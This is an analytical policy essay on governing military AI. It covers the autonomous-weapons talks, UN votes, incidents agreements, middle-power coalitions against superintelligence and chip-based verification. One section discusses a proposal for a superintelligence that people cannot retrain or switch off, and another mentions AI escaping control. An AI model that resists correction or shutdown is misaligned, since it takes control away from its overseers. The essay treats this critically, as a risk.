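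In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly proposed 25 days of negotiations, with a draft protocol due in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

The CCW's review conference in November agreed to two years of work but did not commit to a protocol. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, prevented treaty negotiations. A group of government experts will instead draft "an international instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement.

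The United States wanted voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Most governments replied that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. The laws do cover some uses of these weapons, since an army that bombs a market breaks the law whether or not software chose the target. But they do not specify how much a commander must understand about a weapon before letting it select targets.

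*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the result. The Swiss view is fair given what the consensus rule allowed, but the United States and Russia will have the same power to block a treaty in 2028. The draft could still be useful, since the states that want a treaty could take a finished text to another forum and sign it there.

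### Votes in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. Its disarmament resolutions aren't binding, but they show where governments stand, and a majority can start treaty negotiations. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each text before the full Assembly.

| Subject | Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
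| Autonomous weapons | Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| Autonomous weapons | Committee, 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| Autonomous weapons | Committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| Autonomous weapons | Committee, 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |
| Military AI in general | Full Assembly, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against |
| AI in nuclear command | Full Assembly, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against |

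The 2023 and 2025 committee counts come from *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), both by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. Total support has barely changed in four years, but the United States now opposes the resolution on autonomous weapons, which it previously supported. In 2026 it voted against the resolution along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

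Some states that feel threatened by a neighbour have been cautious about limits. When the full General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in 2024, Ukraine, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania abstained, as did India, Israel and Turkey, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The vote lists in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) show that Poland and Turkey abstained again a year later, but Ukraine, India and the three Baltic states did not. The 2025 text was easy to accept because it only looked towards future negotiations.

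The Netherlands and South Korea led the resolution on military AI in general. According to a United Nations transcript, 63 states had co-sponsored it by the time they presented it, and its main new element was three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024. This time it objected that the resolution could lead towards "a global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

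### AI in nuclear command

Mexico proposed the resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It demands that people keep control and oversight of these systems and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming this. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

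*Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, describes their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. Britain, France and the United States complained that the text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Pakistan said the text omitted other risks from combining AI with nuclear weapons and did not account for differences in how states run their forces and how much they disclose.

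A government can therefore vote against the resolution without wanting machines to launch nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the 2022 American promise to keep a human involved in decisions on nuclear use. They accepted much the same principle in their own words, but not in a text that other states wrote and could use to question them.

RSIS concludes that the nuclear powers opposed even a non-binding text because it might create expectations about their conduct. If so, that would be encouraging for the states that wrote it, but the nuclear powers also risked little by voting no. If a nuclear-armed state published a policy it had not already announced, that would be a better sign of influence. India and Pakistan, which abstained, may be easier to persuade than the six that voted no.

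### REAIM and the Political Declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea began the REAIM summits in 2023 as a forum outside the UN for discussing responsible military AI. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners attend. The summits produce voluntary documents on topics such as legal review, testing and human involvement. States can endorse these documents without changing their laws.

About 60 countries endorsed the texts of the first two summits, in The Hague and Seoul. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the text. Those 35 included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

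Ariga gives two explanations. One is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every state would gain if all showed restraint but each fears that its rivals will cheat. The other is uncertainty about relations with Washington or Beijing, which made some governments wary of endorsing principles that a great power might later oppose. A researcher who advised on the process told Reuters that some governments were also uncomfortable because the new text was more concrete.

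The prisoner's dilemma better explains why states might ignore the text than why they refused to sign it, since a government could sign a voluntary document and carry on as before. The timing fits the second explanation better. China endorsed the 2023 text but not the 2024 one, yet the number of endorsing states stayed at about 60. It fell sharply only when the United States stayed out too. But the text became more concrete at the same summit, so the drop can't be attributed to the US absence alone.

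The United States had launched its own voluntary agreement at the 2023 summit, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It asks states to review weapons for legality, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems throughout their life cycles and make it possible to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control of nuclear decisions, but the United States dropped that passage when it revised the text later that year.

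By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, though not China or Russia. It has no inspectors or penalties. Smaller states took on some of the work: Austria led a group on oversight, Canada and Portugal led one on accountability, and Bahrain and the United States led one on testing. These groups could be valuable even if the United States lost interest, because the Portuguese and Canadian armed forces need ways to test their own systems. The declaration could do less to calm a crisis between the great powers, because China and Russia never joined and the United States now puts speed first.

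### Do treaties work without the great powers?

If the Geneva talks fail in 2028, states that want binding rules have two precedents for going ahead on their own. In the 1990s, Canada invited governments unhappy with weak CCW rules on landmines to negotiate a full ban elsewhere, and they completed it in 1997. In October 2016, a majority in the UN General Assembly's First Committee voted to hold a conference the following year on banning nuclear weapons, according to *UN votes to negotiate nuclear weapons ban* (2026) by the doctors' group IPPNW. The United States, China and Russia have not joined the landmine treaty or the nuclear ban treaty that came out of that conference.

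The landmine treaty changed what its members did, and they have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Campaigners who track mine casualties recorded about 9,000 in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013. The treaty may not explain the whole decline, since some wars ended in that period and the states that joined may have cared least about keeping mines. Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the ban also influenced states outside it, including the United States. But the United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, before the treaty existed.

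Support for the ban weakened among states that came to fear invasion. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, and Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations. Russia had never joined and had laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Recorded casualties worldwide rose above 6,000 in 2024.

The nuclear ban has had less effect on weapons because none of its members had nuclear weapons when they joined. At the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, the 75 members called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control in view of AI. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026). No NATO member has joined the treaty, nor has Japan, South Korea or Australia.

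Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, pointed to a new British inquiry about veterans of nuclear tests and a broader French compensation law as signs of the UN conference's influence. Both came within days of the conference, but campaigners had sought redress for decades, and neither measure affects today's arsenals. The members agreed on a UN-run programme to match communities harmed by tests with offers of help, as 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports.

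A treaty on autonomous weapons would fall between these two cases. Many possible members make or buy such weapons, so they would have something to give up, as the members of the landmine treaty did. But states near Russia would find AI-guided drones even harder to give up than mines. A narrow ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably last longer than a ban on all of them, because Poland could keep drones that attack tanks. But Russia would still be free to use the banned weapons, and Poland might then want them too.

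### Human control of nuclear launch

Human control of nuclear launch has much support in principle, so a government could try to make commitments to it more specific. The 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi does not cover Russia, India or Pakistan, and neither the United States nor China can see how the other's warning software influences its leaders.

A more useful promise would specify which steps require a person. For example, India and Pakistan could each declare that no alert from software alone would start launch preparations, and that at least one human team would check any such alert against a different kind of sensor. Although neither could verify the other's promise, it would give officers on both sides a rule to cite when pressed to hurry. Both countries would give up little, since neither wants to fight a nuclear war because of a software error.

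India and Pakistan have kept up modest agreements even when relations were bad. Every January since 1992, they have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations under a promise not to attack them. A 2005 agreement requires each to warn the other before testing a ballistic missile. Either government could propose adding a paragraph about AI to these agreements without waiting for the United States or China.

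### An autonomous-incidents agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and some collided. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, forbade mock attacks such as aiming guns at a passing ship, and set signals for announcing manoeuvres. Naval officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or require inspections.

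Serious incidents became rarer afterwards, although relations between the two countries also improved for a time. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Encounters with uncrewed craft show why one is needed. A Chinese naval vessel seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines in 2016 and returned it five days later. In 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed.

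An autonomous-incidents agreement could have four rules:

- uncrewed craft broadcast a signal that identifies their owner and shows that nobody is aboard;
- they keep a minimum distance from crewed ships and aircraft, and never simulate an attack;
- the owner keeps an officer on duty who can answer a call and order the craft to withdraw;
- if a craft causes damage, its owner shares the relevant part of its records within a fixed time.

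The 1972 agreement relied on captains to read signals and use their judgement. A patrol drone follows its programming, so the rules would have to be precise enough for engineers to write into software. The first rule would be hard to apply to submarines and their drones because they depend on staying hidden.

A state could also abuse the agreement by attacking deliberately and blaming a malfunction. The duty to share records would make this harder, but a government can edit records. It might be better to let each state claim only one or two accidents, after which the others would treat any more as deliberate. Even that would not stop a government that had decided on war. The agreement is for governments that want to avoid war but might mistake a malfunctioning drone for an attack.

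Small states and middle powers can act without waiting for an American or Chinese initiative. Britain signed its own incidents-at-sea agreement with the Soviet Union in 1986, and Norway did the same in 1990. Japan and South Korea signed similar agreements with Russia in the early 1990s. Since 2014, more than 20 Pacific navies have had a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea. Singapore or Australia could propose adding a chapter on uncrewed ships to the code at one of the navies' regular meetings, which the Chinese and American navies attend.

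### Regional notification

Neighbours could also agree to announce large drone exercises, tests of armed swarms and patrols near a border in advance. If South Korea expects 500 Japanese drones over the sea on Tuesday morning, its officers will know why the drones are there if its warning software flags them. A notice is easy to check against radar, and it doesn't reveal how the drones work.

Hosting an international notification system can be a small task. Under the Hague Code of Conduct, more than 140 states promise to announce missile and rocket launches, and Austria runs the office that receives and passes on the notices. A similar office for autonomous systems would need a few staff, secure communications and a government that all members trust to forward messages quickly.

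The main weakness of notification agreements is that states can evade or ignore them, as Russia has done in Europe. Under the Vienna Document, European states must announce large exercises weeks in advance, but Russia avoided this by calling some of its exercises surprise inspections of readiness. In February 2022 Ukraine used the agreement to demand an explanation for the Russian troops near its border, and Russia gave none. The agreement did not stop the invasion, but Russia's refusal warned other governments that the build-up was not routine, which is useful if they act on it.

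| Measure | Who could start it | Who could host it | Does it need a great power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Any nuclear-armed state, by announcing its own policy | The UN, or the two rivals in turn | No for India and Pakistan, yes for the largest arsenals |
| Autonomous-incidents agreement | Any state whose forces regularly meet a rival's | An existing naval meeting, or a state such as Singapore | Only if the rival is one |
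| Notice of drone exercises | Any group of neighbours | A regional body or a neutral state such as Austria | No |
| A binding treaty on autonomous weapons | The seven countries that led in Geneva | The General Assembly, or any willing government | Not to begin, but it would limit fewer dangerous weapons |

States without nuclear weapons can't take part directly in a promise about launches, but they can join the other three. Small states with little money can also use the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. It set up a centre on AI and security in the summer of 2026 and planned to launch a forum on military AI in October, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France helped pay for the centre. Its head was vague about what the forum would do, so a government that brought a draft incidents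 agreement might have more influence there than its size suggests.

### A middle-power agreement to prevent superintelligence

Rules for drones would do nothing about a country that built superintelligence. Some researchers think middle powers should try to prevent anyone from building it, because middle powers would lose whether or not the developer kept control of it.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, proposes an agreement that middle powers could begin on their own. Members would ban dangerous AI research at home and let other members verify their compliance. They would restrict trade with nonmembers, so that pressure to join would grow with every new member. They would also treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to every member's security and prepare to respond together, with force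 only as a last resort.

Starting such a coalition would be difficult. Suppose that being shut out costs a country 2 per cent of its income for every tenth of the world economy inside the coalition, and that joining costs 5 per cent, through lost AI benefits and American retaliation. A country would then gain by joining only once the members made up more than a quarter of the world economy. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea together produce a little more than that. They could pass the threshold if they all joined at once, but on these figures no country would want to join first.

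Even a coalition that reached the threshold might not stop a great power. On the same assumptions, it would cost the United States less than 6 per cent of its income. A government that expected superintelligence to multiply its economy, or feared that China would build it first, might willingly accept that loss. Using force against a nuclear-armed state would bring back the dangers of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

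Amadori and colleagues don't expect trade pressure to be enough on its own, so they want the campaign to help persuade the great powers that superintelligence threatens them too, since a machine that escaped American control would endanger Americans first. On this view, a coalition makes it easier for Washington and Beijing to accept a ban that neither would propose alone. The argument depends on leaders coming to believe in the danger. The coalition might need very little leverage over leaders who did, but it would probably have too little to move those who didn't.

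Limits on training frontier models would be easier to verify than limits on drone software in one respect, because the training takes large data centres that are visible in satellite images. But a limit on computing power would have to fall as researchers found more efficient methods. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that needed 100,000 chips in 2026 would need about 6,000 in 2030, which would be much easier to hide.

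### Forethought's two-stage plan

Forethought, a British research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, assumes that someone, most likely an American company, will build superintelligence. It expects that the United States will, by default, become dominant militarily and economically, and gives the example of America producing 99 per cent of world output. It proposes that democratic middle powers keep as much leverage as they can while AI advances, then use that leverage to ensure the superintelligence will refuse to help anyone crush them.

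The first stage relies on the United States needing help against China. Middle powers would support the United States and keep supplying its chip industry in return for access to frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. They would also host data centres, use AI widely and buy large stakes in AI companies, so that cutting them off would be expensive. Forethought hopes access alone might be enough. AI has to be combined with factories, workers and expertise, most of which are outside the United States, so other countries might keep much of the wealth it creates.

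If Washington refused access, they would turn to China. Forethought recognises that this means threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States, and that hardly any politician would consider it today. It expects attitudes to change as people realise how powerful AI is becoming. The change would have to be enormous, because Taiwan can't credibly threaten to supply the country that claims its territory, and Japan and South Korea rely on American troops. Chinese open-weight models are a more believable fallback, because a government can download them without changing its alliances.

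Later in the first stage, allies would demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the centres if the United States withdrew access to its AI. This threat is meant to hold the United States to its promise after it no longer needs allied chips. But the switches would also create the problem Schelling described in his gunfight. If the allies suspected that American engineers were about to disable the switches, they would have to use them at once or lose them. The United States, knowing this, would have a reason to disable them early and in secret.

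In the second stage, which is harder still, developers would train the superintelligence to refuse any order to attack middle powers or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought argues, optimistically, that the United States would give up little, because it has no wish to conquer Britain or Japan. It would gain their cooperation, and they would have no reason to attack American data centres or threaten nuclear war.

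Forethought also raises objections to its own proposal. The guarantee holds only if the United States cannot retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it or destroy the computers it runs on. Americans would therefore be giving a machine permanent military and political power, which might strike them as insane. Other countries would have to verify the AI's training and also determine whether any group of people and other AI systems could defeat it, which Forethought compares to predicting the winner of a civil war.

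Under this proposal, governments would gradually hand over control to AI that respects other countries, with no single moment when people could no longer take that control back. Middle powers would start pressing now, while they still have leverage, for published rules on how AI in the US government should behave and for military AI that obeys international law.

Those early demands are worth making even if the rest of the plan is impossible. An American military model trained to refuse unlawful orders would give allies some protection, and allies could ask for evidence from tests that it does so. But a gradual transfer of control carries its own danger, because people might discover a serious flaw in the AI only after they had lost the ability to correct it, and the middle powers would share the harm.

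Washington could also divide the group by offering one member a better deal. Japan might drop the demand for kill switches in return for its own permanent access to frontier models, leaving the other members weaker.

### Guarantees built into chips

Hardware might provide some of the reassurance that promises can't. A hardware-enabled guarantee is a device built into an AI chip that proves how the chip is used or blocks forbidden uses. Onni Aarne and James Petrie examine this idea in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

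One design places a second, secure processor beside each AI chip to monitor the instructions and data passing through the chip. Both sit in a sealed case. If someone tries to open it, the processor erases its secret keys and the chip stops working. By combining records from many chips, the system could show that a data centre had not trained a model above an agreed size, without revealing the model.

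States could have the chips report their activity and leave governments to respond to violations, or they could load agreed rules onto the chips to block forbidden training runs. Automatic blocking works faster, but a mistaken rule could stop legitimate work in many countries at once.

The guarantee has to withstand attack by a government with excellent laboratories and as much time as it wants. Inspectors could open a random sample of chips to look for tampering. If the owner had altered 1 per cent of its chips, checking 300 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. Sampling would not catch chips that the owner never declared. A state that hid 5 per cent of a stock of two million would have 100,000 chips for a secret project, including older ones made without any guarantee.

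Aarne and Petrie treat existing chips as one of the main obstacles to a full agreement. They also consider covering only the most dangerous sites, which would require fewer new chips. Old chips become less important as they wear out and newer ones outperform them, but that takes years, and AI may advance faster. They find that a broad agreement could remain stable if states feared catastrophe enough and believed that others would comply. A state that thought it could win outright might not meet either condition.

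Chips can more easily verify how much computing a training run used than how the finished model will behave. A chip-based guarantee could therefore support a ban on very large training runs, but it could not by itself ensure that a superintelligence never attacks other countries, as Forethought demands. It could confirm that developers ran an agreed set of tests before using the model, but those tests might miss something.

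Some middle powers could help bring about these guarantees. Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers could offer to build the secure processor into every new AI chip. The United States would be more likely to accept if Chinese chips had to meet the same standard. China would need to inspect the design, because American allies would have produced most of it. Publishing the design would let both countries look for hidden weaknesses, and each could cut open finished chips to check that they matched it.

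Governments would still have to agree on who could change the rules. If a majority of members could, other countries might outvote the United States and shut down its data centres. If the United States could change them alone, the chips would reassure no other country. Requiring the consent of both great powers and a group of middle powers would protect each of them from the others, but it could also leave a bad rule in place for years as AI changed.

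## What research on these states covers and leaves out

Researchers can tell a government very little about how its choice of suppliers, defences or treaties would affect the risk of war. Kempkey and colleagues found that work on AI and the risk of war is mostly about great powers, with some attention to nuclear rivals such as India and Pakistan. Work on middle powers mostly concerns how they can get chips and models, profit from supply chains or influence rules. Few studies examine whether, for example, Japan makes a war with China more or less likely by linking its radars to American targeting software.

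Advisers to small states and middle powers can find evidence on whether using a second cloud provider keeps hospitals running, but hardly any on how neighbouring countries react to that choice.

### Two bodies of work with little overlap

James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen has written three books on AI and war. His *Artificial intelligence and the future of warfare* (2021) has a part on "Military AI superpowers" and a chapter on US-China crises, but no chapter title mentions a smaller state. A review for the Arms Control Association describes his *AI and the Bomb* (2023) as the first comprehensive book on AI and strategic stability. The book discusses states without nuclear weapons as possible triggers of "catalytic" war, in which a third party sets off a nuclear exchange between two others.

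*Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Johnson 2020) suggests future research on how AI might affect deterrence between nuclear and non-nuclear states when an ally relies on extended deterrence. That topic would cover Japan or Germany, but not Indonesia or the effect of a state's choice of AI supplier.

Writers on middle powers have a different blind spot. They focus on power and status, which are easier to write about than the chance of a war that may never happen. Tran complains that research overlooks these states, but studies their influence over AI governance. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025) looks at their place in supply chains and rule-making. Itai Barsade and Michael Horowitz made a similar complaint earlier, in the *Bulletin* article on AI beyond the superpowers, which CNAS (2018) also posted. They argued that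 smaller countries' choices about AI would affect their own power and status.

The size of the gap is uncertain, because researchers who report a gap are usually introducing work meant to fill it, which gives them a reason to overstate it. Cai and Zhang support their claim of a bias towards great powers with four citations rather than a count of studies. The neglect is also uneven. Horowitz's theory that insecure nuclear powers will automate more is largely about North Korea and Pakistan. Researchers have paid less attention to states without nuclear weapons, which are the large majority.

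### Cai and Zhang's five strategies

The most direct attempt to connect smaller states' choices with stability is Cai and Zhang's 2025 article on the "unintended beneficiaries" of military AI. They begin with four traits that, in their view, help AI spread beyond the great powers:

- It is general-purpose. The same software tools can support drones, radar and patrol boats, whereas a state that has learned to enrich uranium must still learn to build a warhead and a missile.
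- Its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, so export controls work poorly.
- Copying it costs little. Once someone has trained a model, an army can load it onto thousands of drones, and the original developer cannot recall a leaked copy.
- It depends on data. Singapore's recordings of drones among tower blocks, or Pakistan's from its mountains, have a value that a great power cannot easily reproduce.

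The four traits do not all favour the same states. Easy copying helps latecomers, but it also means Singapore loses its advantage if someone steals its recordings. And if AI spread as easily as the first three traits imply, controlling a chokepoint would give a state little power. Cai and Zhang could answer that software spreads easily but chips and chipmaking machines don't, but then a state's access to hardware may matter more than any of the four traits.

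They next sort ten states along two dimensions, technological capability and position towards the great powers, which gives five strategies.

| Strategy | Countries | Capability | Position | How the state hopes to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied | Japan, Australia | Medium | Closely aligned | By developing systems and sharing data with the United States |
| Transfer | Pakistan, UAE | Low | Flexible | By buying foreign systems and adapting them |
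| Hedging | Singapore, India | Medium | Flexible | By using several suppliers |
| Chokepoint | Netherlands, South Korea | Medium | Flexible | By controlling something that AI developers need |
| Autonomous | France, Germany | High | Independent | By building its own technology |

The table improves on treating all smaller states as customers because it shows differences that size alone would hide, such as the one between Singapore and the Netherlands. But hedging and chokepoint states have the same capability and position, so the table's two dimensions cannot explain why they behave differently.

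Cai and Zhang's capability dimension also mixes what a state has with what it wants. It runs from dependence on foreign supply, through control of key nodes, to the pursuit of full autonomy. A state that controls a key node is a chokepoint state by definition, and pursuing autonomy is an aim that a poor country could also have.

The categories also overlap. The Netherlands and South Korea are classed as flexible, although both are American treaty allies. Germany is classed as independent, although it relies on American nuclear protection. Japan also makes materials and machines that chip factories need. A researcher could score each country separately on alliance, number of suppliers, chokepoints and domestic production instead of assigning it to one category.

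Cai and Zhang give no rule for choosing their cases. Each country they study illustrates a strategy that seems to work, and they include none that tried the same strategy and failed. Suppose 20 states use several suppliers and only four become more independent as a result. A study of two of those four would make the strategy look reliable. The sample also leaves out Taiwan, which controls a chokepoint and faces a high risk of invasion, and Britain, which is closely aligned but technologically strong.

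Much of the evidence comes from news sites, company pages and other secondary sources. That is often unavoidable with military subjects, but some important claims lack a source or cite one that doesn't support them. Cai and Zhang write that models trained in Pakistan recognise targets in its mountains better than the original Chinese systems. This would be good evidence that local data matters, but they cite no test. They also say that the United States effectively gave up controlling exports of certain map-analysis software within a year, but their source is the January 2020 rule that introduced the control, which cannot show what happened later.

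### Their claims about stability

Cai and Zhang think smaller states both strengthen and weaken strategic stability. On the stabilising side, the United States would find it harder to cut off China's chip supply without Dutch and South Korean cooperation. States with several suppliers are harder to coerce, so great powers have to consult them more. Regional powers with AI-assisted defences can also make a great power more hesitant to intervene.

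Faster systems leave leaders less time to think. Cai and Zhang suspect that smaller states' warning software will be less mature and make more mistakes, which could turn a regional clash into a great-power crisis. Technology may also leak to armed groups. If one attacks a power station with an AI-guided drone, the victim may retaliate against the government it believes supplied the drone.

The article concludes that AI's net effect on stability depends on whether institutions keep up with the technology. That is reasonable, but almost any outcome would fit it, since war could be explained by institutions falling behind and peace by their keeping up. The article does not measure stability or estimate the size of any effect.

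The stabilising effects also mostly concern coercion. A state can be free from American trade pressure and still feel pressed to fire first in a crisis. Making a chip blockade harder to impose could remove a peaceful alternative to force, though it could also remove a provocation. The claimed destabilising effects are closer to what strategic stability means, because false warnings and short decision times directly affect whether a state attacks.

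### Scenarios for small states

Cai and Zhang classify what states already do, while Alexis Colmenares-Zapata, who teaches international relations in Quito, looks ahead to 2050 in *AI amid the US-China Rivalry* (2025). He reviewed publications and government documents, then listed political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal factors that might shape a US-China conflict. Experts rated their importance on a colour scale. He used two of the factors as the axes of a grid: how far technology for manipulating data advances, and how far countries militarise space.

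| | Space becomes less militarised | Space becomes more militarised |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced data manipulation** | The two powers fight in cyberspace and cooperate in space | They compete in both, with armed satellites and bases on the Moon and Mars |
| **Limited data manipulation** | Tensions fall and international standards protect privacy | Digital technology stagnates while war spreads on Earth and in space |

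Colmenares-Zapata uses these scenarios to advise small states to strengthen cyber defence, help write rules for AI and space, train specialists, form security partnerships and combine digital with traditional defences. Most of these measures would be useful in several of the four futures, which is a good reason to start on them now. But he doesn't rank them or estimate their cost, so a government that can afford only two would not learn which to choose.

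He does not say how many experts took part, and he chose them by reputation, so another group might have picked other axes. A grid based on alliance reliability and the survival of nuclear forces would be more useful for judging the risk of war. He also considers small states only after building the scenarios, as countries that must adapt to them, and none of the four futures results from a small state's actions. Both scenarios in the bottom row assume slow progress in AI, which already looks much less likely than when he wrote.

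### The case for including more states

In *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion*, Soliman (2025) argues that if the United States and China dominate the discussion of rules for military AI, the rules will leave out dangers that people elsewhere know better. For example, outside powers have already helped drone warfare spread in the Horn of Africa and the Sahel, and many African states have weak cyber defences. The policy note appeared in a series for a commission on responsible military AI that the Dutch government had launched.

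Soliman says Turkey, South Korea, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE could mediate between the great powers and the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. He recommends working groups for these five states in existing forums, money to help poorer states attend, crisis hotlines, joint tests of military AI and regional talks. South-East Asian governments, for instance, could discuss AI surveillance in the South China Sea.

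The note has no stated method, and its cases are better evidence that these states have AI programmes than that they reduce tensions. Soliman reports that India's army has installed more than 140 AI-based surveillance systems along its borders with China and Pakistan. He does not ask whether the systems make a border crisis safer by exposing false rumours or more dangerous by detecting every patrol. He also describes Turkey as a balancer, while acknowledging that its drone exports may help autonomous weapons spread.

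Some of his figures need checking before anyone uses them. He writes that the United States and China account for over 70 per cent of global investment in military AI, but cites a press release about total military spending. His case for fairness doesn't depend on that number, because a country where others may use autonomous weapons has a good claim to help write the rules, even if its involvement doesn't change the chance of war.

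### Why the gap persists

Secrecy is the most obvious reason for the gaps in this research. Armed forces rarely disclose which software they use, and almost never how it performed in a crisis. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found that even governments' positions on human control remain unclear, partly because governments define the term differently. If two governments promise "human control", one may mean that an officer approves each attack and the other that an officer can stop an attack.

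There are also very few cases to study. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* points out that nuclear theory has always rested on a few crises, models and war games. Cases in which a smaller state's AI affected a nuclear crisis would be rarer still. Johnson wrote in 2020 that the scarcity of cases made discussion of AI and deterrence largely theoretical and speculative. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have since provided evidence about AI in combat, but not about AI causing or preventing a nuclear crisis.

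Research also goes out of date quickly. Cai and Zhang's article, which presents the UAE as a state that gains from military AI, came out in December 2025, about two months before Iranian drones hit data centres there. A careful study might take three years, and the armed forces it describes may have replaced their software twice by then.

Research focuses on the great powers partly because their defence ministries can pay for large projects and give selected researchers access to officials. According to HCSS, the Dutch institute that published Soliman's note, Johnson advises parts of the American and British governments, including the Pentagon. This role need not bias his findings, but large governments tend to ask about their own forces. Middle powers can fund research on different questions. Britain funded the series that includes Soliman's note, although he chose his own topic.

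Even writers who object to the neglect of these states cover regions unevenly. Cai and Zhang's ten cases and Soliman's five span 12 different countries, none of them in Africa or Latin America. Cai and Zhang also cite no sources in Japanese, Korean or Arabic for their cases on Japan, South Korea and the UAE. Tender notices, parliamentary questions and local newspapers may contain much of what looks secret to someone who reads only English.

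### Whether the focus on great powers is justified

Researchers may be right to focus on the great powers. The United States, Russia and China have more than 90 percent of the world's nuclear warheads, and a war among them could kill people worldwide. Colmenares-Zapata himself draws on the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who argued that the distribution of power among the strongest states largely shapes how all states behave. On that view, Dutch export policy mostly reflects US pressure, so studying the Netherlands separately would add little.

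The Korean War gives some support to both sides. A small state took the initiative, but it needed a great power's consent. In 1950, Kim Il Sung pressed Stalin for permission to invade South Korea, and the war that followed brought American and Chinese soldiers into combat with each other.

Another study of smaller states may be worth more than another study of great powers, even if great powers cause most of the risk. Suppose smaller states' choices account for 20 per cent of the risk of a great-power war, but only five studies in 100 deal with them. If the value of another study is proportional to its topic's share of the risk divided by the number of existing studies on that topic, one more on smaller states is worth $0.20/5$, nearly five times the $0.80/95$ for one more on great powers. The existing division would be right if smaller states accounted for about 5 per cent of the risk. Nobody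 knows the true share, so this calculation supports some research into what it is, but not a wholesale shift away from studying great powers.

Waltz's argument also concerns what causes wars between great powers. Japan would still need to know how to avoid becoming a target in one.

### Studies that would help

A dataset of who supplies each country's military AI would be a useful starting point. For every known system, researchers could record its purpose, the suppliers of its chips, cloud, model and updates, and whether it shares data with an ally. They could then compare this with the country's treaties, foreign bases and arms purchases. Two people should code each entry separately, and they should not count "unknown" as "none", or secretive states would appear to have no military AI.

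Rare events would be hard to analyse with the dataset. Suppose it covers 60 states, half of them with a single supplier, and records 12 serious crises over ten years. If eight involve single-supplier states and four involve the others, the risk appears twice as high for single-supplier states. But a split at least that uneven would occur nearly 40 per cent of the time even if having a single supplier made no difference. Researchers would do better to count more frequent events, such as military alerts, airspace violations and dangerous encounters at sea.

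Researchers could also compare similar states that made different choices. In a hypothetical case, Estonia connects its radars to an allied targeting system two years before Latvia does. In that time, Russian violations of Estonian airspace rise from 10 a year to 16, while violations of Latvian airspace rise from 10 to 13. The connection might explain three of Estonia's six extra violations, since Latvia's increase suggests that the other three would have happened anyway. Russia might have had another reason to single out Estonia, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison with other pairs. If they chose countries by what those countries did, before looking at the results, they would include the failures that Cai and Zhang leave out.

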